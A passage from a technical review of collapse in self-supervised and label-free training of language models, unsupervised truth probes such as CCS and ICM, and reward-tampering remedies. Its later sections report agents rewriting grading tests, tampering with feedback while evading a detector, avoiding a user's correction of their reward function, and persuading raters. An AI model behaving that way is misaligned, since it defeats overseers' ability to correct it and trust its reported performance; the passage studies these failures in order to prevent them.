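| Majority answer to a rewording | 88.0 | 78.4 | 11.9 |
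| Frozen teacher | 88.4 | 78.0 | 15.9 |
| Averaged teacher | 94.0 | 80.6 | 16.4 |
| Correct answers | 87.2 | 86.6 | 24.6 |

The second and third rows flatter those methods, since both runs later collapsed and the scores reflect the models before that happened.

Updating the teacher raised GSM8K accuracy from 88.40 to 94.01 percent, but the frozen teacher had already produced most of the gain over the untrained model. A pretrained language model is a much better teacher than BYOL's frozen random network, so keeping it frozen does less harm. Training with the averaged teacher gave higher accuracy on GSM8K than training with correct answers, but much lower accuracy on the harder tests.

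With Qwen3-4B-Base, about 25 percent of the frozen teacher's labels were correct throughout training. The averaged teacher's labels improved steadily. The current model's labels improved briefly, and then almost none were correct.

*M-GRPO* (2025) also uses a slowly changing copy of the model to stabilize label-free training, and reports that sampling more solutions per question makes collapse worse. He et al. found the same when they compared 8 samples with 16 and 32. Voting over more samples identifies the model's current most likely answer more reliably, but it doesn't make that answer more likely to be correct.

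### Prevention or delay?

The reported runs are too short to show that an averaged teacher prevents collapse. They lasted 170 to 220 steps on MATH and 300 to 330 on DAPO-14k. At 128 questions per step, that is three or four passes through MATH and about three through DAPO-14k. In He and colleagues' experiments, which used different settings, the best-tuned majority-vote runs had no separate teacher and still lasted about four passes before collapsing.

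The teacher also moved slowly relative to the length of the runs. If the cosine schedule spans 300 steps, the initial model still accounts for about 22 percent of the teacher's weights at the end. For a 200-step run, the share is more than a third. In the scalar model, a slow target could make a collapse take a hundred times as long without preventing it.

The reward does not rule out the same outcome here. If the teacher and student both answer 1 to every question, every student answer matches the teacher's label. Freezing the teacher prevents this if its labels differ between questions, because a student that always answered 1 would then lose most of its reward.

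Some evidence suggests that the averaged teacher does more than delay collapse. Ordinary majority voting collapsed within runs of the same length, while the averaged teacher's labels were becoming more accurate. But DINOv3's patch features also improved for a long time before they deteriorated. A run several times longer, preferably with teachers that update at different speeds, would be a better test.

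### Removing the shared direction

Majority-vote collapse can damage only a narrow set of abilities. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a collapsed model correctly simplified an expression to 109/33 and then gave the sum of the numerator and denominator as 0. For Qwen3-4B-Base, collapse cut accuracy on MATH500 from 73.4 to 2.8 percent but barely changed its score on CRUX, a test of reasoning about code (53.0 to 52.8 percent). The model seems to have learned to put the same wrong number in the answer box while keeping much of its other ability. Collapse under a confidence reward did wider damage, reducing the CRUX score from 50.1 to 8.1 percent.

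A habit of this kind resembles the shared direction in Ding's theory. Ding removed that direction from the digit-sum transformer by forcing it to reverse its answer whenever the two halves of the input swapped places. If h(x) is the ordinary network's output and x̄ is the input with its halves swapped, the modified network uses

z(x) = h(x) − h(x̄)

This subtraction cancels any change that raises h equally for all inputs, so no run collapsed until Ding added a shared bias to the output. Even a fairly weak bias often caused collapse. 132 of 168 runs collapsed when an update moved other answers, through the bias, about 0.3 times as far as it normally moved its own answer.

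Without the added bias, the collapsed solution is impossible. This is stronger protection than a stop-gradient or a slow teacher, but it depends on a symmetry that Ding knew in advance. Mathematics problems in general have no such symmetry. For language models, Ding suggests but did not test milder measures, such as freezing output biases or standardizing the format of answers.

Sharing between problems can also help prevent collapse. Training on one problem can make a model more confident in whatever answers it already gives to the others, which helps those answers settle before a shared bias can flip them. In Ding's simulations with a shared coupling of 0.1, adding a protective coupling of 0.05 or more prevented collapse with up to 32,768 problems. This protection can weaken in a real network. In one transformer, Ding found that it dropped from 0.42 to 0.07, relative to the problem-specific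 part of an update, during the first pass through the data.

### A bonus for varied answers

VICReg's variance term requires outputs to differ between images. Ding's closest counterpart is a bonus for variety across a batch of problems. If p̄ is the average probability of answering + in the batch, the bonus is β times the entropy

H(p̄) = −p̄ ln p̄ − (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)

The bonus is highest when p̄ = ½. The model can still become certain of its answer to each problem, as long as it doesn't give the same answer to all of them. The majority reward lowers uncertainty within each problem while the bonus keeps answers varied across problems, like the two entropies in the formula for mutual information.

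To find how large β must be, suppose that the answers are balanced and a shared bias raises every z by a small amount b. Each probability rises by q(1 − q)b, so p̄ becomes ½ + q(1 − q)b. The slope of the entropy at that point is about −4q(1 − q)b. The bonus therefore pushes each z back by 4β[q(1 − q)]²b, while the majority reward pushes it forward by F′b on average, where F′ is the slope of F. The bias shrinks if

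β > F′ / (4[q(1 − q)]²)

When the model is completely undecided on a problem, q = ½ and F′ = 1/8, which gives a threshold of ½. The threshold is lower when the model is more confident, so any β above ½ suppresses the shared bias.

The formula worked in simulations of the simple model. With β = 0.5 or more, no run collapsed with up to 8,192 problems, and accuracy stayed close to its starting level. With β = 0.25, runs collapsed with 8,192 problems but not with 512.

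Ding then tried the bonus on an ordinary small transformer that started at 82 percent accuracy. Seven of eight runs collapsed without the bonus, two of eight with β = 0.25, and none of 24 with β = 0.5 or more. But accuracy fell to around 50 percent in every condition, no better than guessing. With the larger bonuses, the networks gave confident, evenly balanced answers that had little relation to the digit sums. No simple feature of the input matched those answers more than 58 percent of the time.

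The reason is that shared weights connect problems in more than one pattern. The uniform pattern moves every answer in the same direction, while other patterns move some answers towards + and some towards −, depending on features that may have nothing to do with the task. Ding estimated from the network's gradients a strength of about 14,500 for the uniform pattern and 5,100, 2,500 and 2,300 for the next three, compared with 94 for the average effect of an update on its own problem. Once the bonus blocked the strongest pattern, the next one could take over. As in the watermark problem, the outputs then vary as required but encode the wrong thing.

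The bonus can also favor the wrong amount of variety. If most correct answers are +, pushing the batch towards an even split introduces errors.

A similar collapse can affect models that grade reasoning. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a grader to find the first wrong step in a solution without human labels. The training signal comes from the probabilities that a language model assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" markers after each step. They score several solutions together because earlier examples help the language model judge later ones. But the joint score can be misleadingly high when the grader marks the same error position in every solution, because the first few labels make the language model assign a higher probability to the same labels in later solutions.

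They correct the joint score for this effect and add an entropy bonus, choosing its weight by watching training curves for collapse. Unlike Ding's bonus, this one rewards uncertainty about each solution separately, so it discourages premature certainty but doesn't directly require different solutions to receive different labels. The resulting grader located errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model judging solutions one at a time. Using it as the reward for reinforcement learning made reward hacking less frequent and less severe than using a grader trained on human labels, but did not eliminate it.

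### When a fixed teacher rewards bad text

A frozen teacher prevented the student from changing its own target in the joint-embedding experiments. On-policy distillation also uses a fixed teacher, but the student can still find outputs that the teacher scores too highly. The student writes a response, and a separate language model scores each token by how probable it finds that token after the student's preceding text. The update for a token y after text h depends on

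log P_teacher(y | h) − log P_student(y | h)

so training makes tokens more likely when the teacher finds them more probable than the student does.

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares a run that raised accuracy on competition problems from 20.9 to 37.1 percent with one that collapsed. The collapsed run used Qwen3-4B to teach the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per response.

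| Model | Accuracy (%) | Responses cut off at the limit (%) | Severely repetitive responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Student before training | 0.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Student after training | 5.4 | 99.4 | 38.0 |

The loss settled as smoothly as in the successful run, and the student's accuracy even rose a little. Cui and colleagues traced the failure to preferences that existed before training. They ranked the initial student's responses by the teacher's score and found unusually many long and repetitive ones in the top tenth. The teacher rarely wrote such text itself, but repetition is easy to predict once it has started, so the teacher may still give repetitive continuations high probabilities.

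In on-policy distillation, a teacher with fixed weights scores text that the student generates, whereas the frozen teacher in Co-rewarding writes its own solutions and supplies only a final answer as the label. On-policy distillation can therefore steer the student towards text where the teacher's judgement is poor. This can't happen when an image encoder is trained with a frozen teacher, because the images come from a dataset.

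Average accuracy over four competitions was between 10.2 and 10.5 percent whether the teacher had 4, 8 or 30 billion parameters, so larger teachers did not solve the problem. Ignoring responses that reached the length limit raised accuracy to 13.2 percent with the smallest teacher, even though only about 10 percent of responses then contributed to training. Training the student on worked solutions first gave 16.4 percent and avoided the collapse from the beginning. The first remedy requires someone to identify the bad behaviour, while the second makes it rare enough that later training reinforces little of it.

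### Rewards from outside the model

He and colleagues distinguish these internal rewards, which come from a model's own answers or confidence, from external ones. An external reward may come from existing text, such as when the model has to predict the next passage, or from a procedure that checks solutions. Testing a program is usually much easier than writing it, and a proof checker can verify in seconds a proof that took a mathematician years to find. If the checking procedure is separate from the model, changing the model's weights can't change the result for a given solution.

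Their own experiment used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions take some search to find but only arithmetic to check. They trained two Qwen models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote solutions and then judged whether they were correct, and its judgements served as the reward.

Both models reached higher accuracy than when rewarded for confidence, and neither showed the usual rise and collapse. Reward accuracy dipped around step 200, which He and colleagues interpret as an attempt to exploit the checker. It then recovered and stayed above 50 percent, while the share of correct solutions continued to rise.

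This is encouraging, but it isn't a clean test of an external reward, because the model judged its own solutions. It could still have collapsed by approving everything, which would have earned every solution full reward. Its judgements may have stayed accurate enough to avoid this only because the arithmetic was easy. The result also depended on how well the model followed instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both and improved from just over 60 percent accuracy to more than 80.

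Replacing the model's own judgement with a calculator would remove the approve-everything solution, because the calculator would reject any expression that missed the target. Many tasks have no check that is as complete and easy to run. A program can pass an incomplete set of tests without working properly, and the boat in CoastRunners exploited a score supplied entirely by the game.

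## Confidence and variance terms in the search for what a model believes

The rewards in the last two sections score what a language model writes. Another line of research looks for the model's beliefs in its activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. A model that imitates human writing will repeat common misconceptions, and one that learns from human ratings may write falsehoods that raters miss. If the activations still differ between true statements and these false ones, researchers could use them to find errors that no human would catch.

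The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Researchers normally train probes on statements that people have labelled true or false. People can't provide these labels for questions beyond human knowledge, and a probe trained on human labels may learn what people believe instead of what the model believes. Logical consistency is a possible substitute for labels, because a statement and its negation can't both be true.

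### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned this rule into a training loss. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), makes two texts from each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The language model stays frozen and processes both. A probe then turns the activations φ for each text into a probability that the text is true:

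p = σ(θ·φ + b)

Training adjusts θ and b, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Let p₊ be the probability for the "Yes" text and p₋ the one for the "No" text. They should add up to 1, so the first part of the loss, the consistency term, is

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)²

A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text satisfies this perfectly and carries no information, just like a constant encoder. Burns and colleagues therefore added a confidence term:

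min(p₊, p₋)²

| Probe | p₊ | p₋ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rejects both answers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fairly sure of "Yes" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Certain of "Yes" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certain of "No" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The confidence term penalizes the constant answer, as VICReg's variance term does. But it is computed on one question at a time, so it doesn't penalize a probe that answers "Yes" to everything. To exclude that probe, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation before training, and do the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then has the same average score, b, on both groups, so it can't score every "Yes" text above zero and every "No" text below.

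The loss does not determine which answers are true, since reversing all of them leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues reported whichever of the two ways of assigning true and false was more accurate on each test set.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on ten datasets with six language models. CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2 percent, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. These averages omit one model that had already trained on most of the datasets. Starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions cut the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. In 2022 this looked like early evidence that a probe could recover knowledge that a model's answers did not reflect.

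### What the confidence term does

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) removed each term in turn. On film reviews, probes for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model reached 87 percent accuracy with both terms, 81 percent with confidence alone and 60 percent with consistency alone. On product reviews, the figures were 93, 94 and 67 percent, in the same order.

If the confidence term only ruled out an answer of 0.5, any other way of ruling it out should work as well. Schouten and Bloem fixed the length of θ at 1 and removed the directions in which the training activations did not vary. With consistency alone, accuracy was still only 58 percent on film reviews and 64 percent on product reviews.

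The reason is the same as in the scalar model. Suppose a pair of texts scores 2 and −1.8 along one direction, and 0.02 and 0.01 along another. Only the first pair of scores has opposite signs, but the second has the smaller sum, so the consistency term gives it a lower loss. The term therefore rewards directions in which the activations barely vary, much as the matching loss rewards a small w. The confidence term pulls the probe towards directions with high variance.

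Schouten and Bloem argue that the sum should be small relative to the scores. Dividing the sum by the length of each pair gives 0.07 for the first direction and 1.3 for the second, which reverses the ranking. They express this as an eigenvalue problem, whose solution is about as accurate as CCS and doesn't depend on a random starting point.

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses only variance, finding the direction in which data vary most. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) cites a calculation that PCA, applied to the differences between paired activations, is 97 to 98 percent as effective as CCS. However, PCA finds truth only if truth is what varies most in those differences.

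### Arbitrary features are consistent too

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe can reach zero CCS loss without tracking truth. For any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. If a probe outputs p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h, the two values always add up to 1 and the smaller is 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

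Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem starts from an ordinary probe and any other way of answering the questions. Wherever the two disagree, replace p₊ and p₋ with 1 − p₊ and 1 − p₋. The consistency term becomes

(1 − p₊ + 1 − p₋ − 1)² = (p₊ + p₋ − 1)²

which is the same as before. The original confidence term could change, because it only checks for values near 0. Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric version that also checks for values near 1:

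min(p₊, p₋, 1 − p₊, 1 − p₋)²

For example, changing 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.8 reverses the answer but leaves both terms at 0.01. Similarly, swapping cats and dogs in Saunshi and colleagues' example left the contrastive loss unchanged.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore planted distracting features in real datasets.

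In the first experiment, the language model Chinchilla processed film reviews, and the probes were meant to detect whether each review was positive. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. PCA and a clustering method then separated the prompts by the added word, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. CCS probes varied with their random starting values, but many identified the added word with 100 percent accuracy.

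A more realistic version added a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again at random. All the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a model trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat her opinion several times to get a similar effect. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes reproduced her wrong answers on new texts about companies, while the other methods mostly didn't. Probes trained with labels worked well throughout, so the correct answers were still in the activations.

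### Can a banana probe have a low loss?

One reader objected that the first result seemed impossible. Both texts in a pair end with the same planted word, so a probe that detects "Banana" gives p₊ = p₋ = 1 for half the reviews and p₊ = p₋ = 0 for the rest. The consistency term is then 1, its maximum.

The researchers replied that the probe detects a combination of the planted word and the label before it.

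| End of the text | "Banana" detector | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 1 | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 0 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 0 | 1 |

In the last column, the two texts of each pair get opposite values, so the loss is zero. CCS takes its final answer from the average of p₊ and 1 − p₋, which is 1 for every banana review and 0 for every shed review. The first theorem constructs this probe.

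A linear probe can compute the combination only if the language model already represents it along its own direction. Subtracting each group's average removes the label but not the combination, because half of each group ends in each word. The researchers had seen directions for such combinations in unpublished plots. One reader doubted that language models generally represent combinations this way, and the researchers agreed that this broader idea was speculative.

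More aggressive normalization would not easily fix this. Whether "positive" is a true description also depends on a combination, in this case of the label and the review, so removing all such combinations would also remove the information about whether the label is true.

### Whose belief?

A language model has to keep track of what many people believe to predict what they will write. Alice's beliefs are as consistent under negation as anyone's, so Farquhar and colleagues expect them to satisfy stricter consistency rules too. They also acknowledge a more mundane explanation for their second experiment, which is that the probe may only have detected whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt matched.

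Even a probe trained with labels may stop tracking what it was trained to detect. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, used labelled questions to find a factuality direction in Google's Gemma 3. They then replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious. The direction still separated right from wrong answers to general questions, but it reversed them for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" The probe's training data had included prompts telling the model to give opposite answers, so a simple change in answering style doesn't explain the reversal.

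### VINC-S

In spring 2023, a team at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, began work on a successor to CCS called VINC-S. The letters stand for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. The team started from PCA on paired differences and asked why it worked. Along a given direction, let A be a statement's score and B the score of its negation. Then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

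PCA maximizes the variance of the difference between a statement's score and its negation's score, which equals the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. It therefore favours directions in which scores vary widely across statements and a high score for a statement goes with a low score for its negation. These properties correspond roughly to confidence and consistency, but PCA can trade one for the other. A perfectly consistent feature with variances of 1 and a covariance of −1 gives 4, while an inconsistent one with variances of 3 and no covariance gives 6, so PCA selects the inconsistent one.

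VINC-S gives each part its own weight and adds two more terms.

| Term | What it rewards | Counterpart in VICReg |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Different scores for different statements | Variance |
| Invariance | Equal scores for paraphrases of a statement | Invariance |
| Negative covariance | Opposite scores for a statement and its negation | None |
| Supervision | Different average scores for statements labelled true and false | None |

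This probe uses paraphrases as the views. Its covariance term has little in common with VICReg's, because VICReg's compares different outputs of an encoder and the probe has only one output.

Each term has the form wᵀMw, where w is the probe's direction and M is a matrix computed from the activations. For variance, M is the sum of the covariance matrices of the statements and of their negations, after averaging over paraphrases. For invariance, it is minus the average covariance among paraphrases of the same statement. A weighted sum of such terms has the same form, so the problem is to maximize wᵀMw for the combined M, with the length of w fixed at 1. Setting the derivative of

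wᵀMw − λ(wᵀw − 1)

to zero gives Mw = λw, so w must be an eigenvector of M. The objective then equals λ, and the best probe is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. A computer can find it directly, without gradient descent. Since w and −w score equally well, labels still have to settle which end means true.

The team tested VINC-S on language models that answer truthfully when "Alice" appears in the prompt and make systematic errors when "Bob" does. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on harder ones with Bob. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows scores averaged over all layers for paraphrases in a standardized format.

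| Method | Transfer score |
|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | 0.648 |
| Supervision term only (difference in means) | 0.63 |
| Variance and negation terms only (PCA on paired differences) | 0.611 |

All the best settings included variance and left out negation consistency, which lowered the average score across layers. At the earliest layer where probes could read the answers well, almost any setting with a variance term did about equally well. The team had expected variance to be useless because it seemed unprincipled, whereas negation consistency was the original motivation for CCS. Paraphrase invariance may have helped slightly.

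The differences are small, and the team calls the project's empirical side "largely unsuccessful". In joint-embedding training, a variance term lets the encoder learn new features. Here the language model is frozen, so the term can only affect which existing feature is selected. It can't favor truth over a more prominent feature that is equally stable under paraphrase, just as VICReg can't filter out the watermark.

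### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels instead of a direction. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), uses a pretrained language model to label a whole dataset and then fine-tunes the model on those labels. It looks for labels with high mutual predictability:

P = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

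The model predicts each example's label given all the other examples and their labels. If the labels follow a concept the model has learned, such as mathematical correctness, it should predict each one confidently. But it can also do so if every label is the same.

Suppose four claims form two pairs, each consisting of "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". Suppose also that the model predicts each correct label with probability 0.8, but predicts "True" with probability 0.99 when all the other labels are "True". Using natural logarithms, P is −0.89 for the correct labels and −0.04 when every label is "True", so the uniform labels score higher.

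*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats mutual predictability as an approximation to the joint probability of all the labels that takes less compute. It finds that the two are close when the model has little more to learn from additional examples. If every label were "True", the first would be arbitrary and would lower the joint probability, whereas mutual predictability scores even that label given all the others. With thousands of examples, though, this difference would hardly matter.

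Wen and colleagues instead subtract the number of logical contradictions, I, from the score:

U = αP − I

They usually start with α = 50. In the four-claim example, the uniform labels contain two contradictory pairs, which the formula counts in both orders, so U is about −2 − 4 = −6. For the correct labels it is about −45. The penalty is far too small to change the ranking. Wen and colleagues also found that maximizing U left many contradictions, so their algorithm repairs them directly:

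1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely.
3. If two labels contradict each other, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Accept the new labels if U rises. If it falls, accept them with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.

The repair step makes uniform labels impossible for paired comparisons, because one claim in each pair has to be false. The rule for mathematics is that two different answers can't both be true, which by itself would still allow every answer to be labeled "False". Without these rules, the search almost always ended in uniform labels on Alpaca, a dataset of paired chatbot responses, but rarely did so on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

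The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama 3 models. The last column is for models fine-tuned on labels from outside the model, which were correct answers for the first two tasks and crowdworkers' judgements for Alpaca.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

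ICM guessed which of two blog posts a man wrote with about 80 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent for human judges. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons for training an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

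ICM can find only concepts that the model already associates with the task. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance.

Coherence does not identify the model's own view either. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to predict how different groups of people answer opinion surveys. On one international survey, accuracy was 71.7 percent with examples labelled by ICM and 71.2 percent with examples showing the groups' real answers. Equally accurate but less coherent labels worked less well. Accuracy did not improve significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and it fell for Brazil. The successes are useful for predicting opinions, but they also support Farquhar and colleagues' concern, because many incompatible sets of beliefs can each be coherent.

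### Tests on harder data

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) reports that simple methods explain much of ICM's success. On Alpaca, showing the model one example with a random label scored within a point of showing it several correctly labelled ones. Fine-tuning on the model's first guesses, after making them logically consistent, nearly matched fine-tuning on correct labels on both Alpaca and school mathematics.

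ICM's high score on TruthfulQA may partly reflect leaked label information. Its consistency rule used information about which responses to a question shared the same correct label, so one obviously false response could reveal the labels of the others.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have required correct labels to measure accuracy against.

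The simpler methods fell behind when the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Shrivastava and colleagues found that correct labels became more useful with more data, while self-generated ones mostly didn't. Some runs that kept generating new labels during fine-tuning collapsed to between 50 and 55 percent accuracy within two passes through the data. Generating the labels once and keeping them fixed prevented the collapse, but the larger dataset still didn't improve results.

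Standard benchmarks may also be unusually easy for these methods. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets with three difficulties that real applications are likely to have. They tested CCS, PCA and a less compute-intensive relative of ICM that repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples. They did not test ICM itself.

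The first difficulty was that another feature could be more prominent than truth. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On politicians' statements, almost every method tracked political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even when the prompt asked about correctness.

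Questions without a correct answer were another problem. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics questions with political value judgements, on which a good method should be unsure, but every unsupervised method was about as confident on the politics as on the mathematics. The confidence term in CCS encourages this because it penalizes an answer of 0.5 even where 0.5 is appropriate.

The last difficulty was imbalanced data, because someone searching for malicious computer commands will have mostly harmless examples to train on. When at least 99 percent of the training examples were harmless, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75 at ranking harmless commands above malicious ones, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

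## Keeping a learner from influencing its own target

In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm receives the reward as a plain number. The simplest update multiplies this number by the gradient of the log-probability of the action the agent took. No derivative passes through the reward, just as none passes through a target behind a stop-gradient. But the agent can still influence its reward, because its actions change the world in which the reward is measured.

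Suppose an agent can either do its job, which gives a reading of 1, or push on the sensor, which achieves nothing but gives a reading of 10. It pushes with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The average update to z is then

10q(1 − q) − q(1 − q) = 9q(1 − q)

This equals the slope of the average reading, 10q + (1 − q), so blocking derivatives removes nothing from the update. Trial and error picks up every effect of an action on the reading, including its effect on the sensor. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists some forms this takes in AI agents, such as rewriting the tests that grade a program.

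*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses the problem with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can gain reward by influencing a variable only if that variable lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to a reward. A designer can therefore remove the reason to tamper by cutting the paths that run through the reward mechanism. The designs below cut the path in the objective, without changing the world.

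### Scoring plans by the current reward function

An agent that plans ahead normally adds up the rewards it expects to receive, and whatever reward function is in place at the time will compute each of them. Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative that they trace to a 2007 proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at time t and Θₜ the reward function in place then. At time k, the agent chooses the plan that maximizes

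Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), summed over all times t after k

The present reward function scores the whole plan, so reprogramming it to pay more later earns nothing.

In their example, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. The designers want only diamonds there, but the initial reward function has the signs reversed. Stepping on certain tiles flips the signs, and visiting the user corrects them. The table shows the final rewards for one diamond and two rocks.

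| Agent | Behaviour | Measured reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Makes both signs positive and gathers everything | 3 | −1 |
| Current reward function, anticipating changes to it | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current reward function, ignoring changes to it | Accepts the correction and gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent that anticipates changes to its reward function does worst by the intended measure. If the user corrected the function, the agent would stop gathering rocks, which counts as a loss under the current function. The agent therefore protects the function from changes by the user as well as by itself. The agent that ignores changes plans as if the current function would govern all its later actions, so it has no reason to avoid the user or to seek out the tiles.

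This rule is close to a stop-gradient, since the reward function is constant within each decision and may change before the next. One drawback is that the agent may act inconsistently, pushing rocks into the goal area and later having to remove them. The argument also assumes that changing the reward function has no other use, but Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. The rule does not protect the function's inputs either. An agent that covers a camera leaves the reward function intact, so Everitt and colleagues treat that as a separate problem.

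### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, separate the action the agent carries out from the action that training reinforces. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, called the query. Training makes the query more or less likely depending on its rating. The rating covers an action's long-term consequences, so the agent maximizes only the rating for the current step.

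Tampering can still corrupt the ratings, but the corruption no longer favours the action that caused it. In the sensor example, let the supervisor's honest rating be 1 for doing the job and 0 for pushing the sensor, and let a push add 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. Since the agent pushes with probability q regardless of the query, the average ratings are 1 + 10q for the job and 10q for pushing. The average update becomes

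q(1 − q)[10q − (1 + 10q)] = −q(1 − q)

The 10q term cancels, and pushing becomes less likely. Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds whenever corruption adds the same amount to every query's rating.

The method was tested in a three-dimensional environment where an agent collects apples. The distance between two movable blocks stores the agent's feedback, so the agent can tamper with that feedback by picking up a block.

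| Training method | Episodes with tampering (%) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78 | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84 | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18 | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6 | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent cannot corrupt | 6 | 14.8 |

The detector had worked well on an earlier agent, but the new agent learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes. Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval of single steps. An agent trained this way picked up blocks that lay on its route, but had no reason to go looking for them. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering and brought the rate down to 6 percent, the same as for an agent with nothing to gain from tampering.

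The supervisor in this experiment was a network that had already learned the task from true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge actions without seeing their results, because the agent never carries out an action in order to have it rated. The proof also fails if an action raises only its own rating, as when an assistant persuades its user that persuasion is helpful. If pushing the sensor added 10 only to ratings of pushing, the update would be q(1 − q)(10q − 1). Pushing would die out if q started below 0.1 and become the only action if q started above 0.1. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can tolerate such actions while they are rare, which fits this calculation.

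### Path-specific objectives

Some parts of the world are hard to put into a reward function. A news recommender can get more clicks by changing its users' tastes, but few people would want to write down which tastes it should produce. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call such parts delicate. Their rule scores an action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have under a default action.

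Suppose a balanced article gets 0.6 clicks on average today and leaves tomorrow's average at 0.6. An inflammatory article gets 0.5 today but changes the reader's tastes so that tomorrow's average is 0.9. An ordinary agent compares totals of 1.2 and 1.4 and shows the inflammatory article. With the balanced article as the default, the path-specific objective scores tomorrow's clicks using the tastes the reader would have had after reading the balanced article. The inflammatory article then scores 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the agent shows the balanced one. The agent gains nothing by changing tastes or by preserving them, so it wouldn't try to stop a reader from changing their mind after a good argument.

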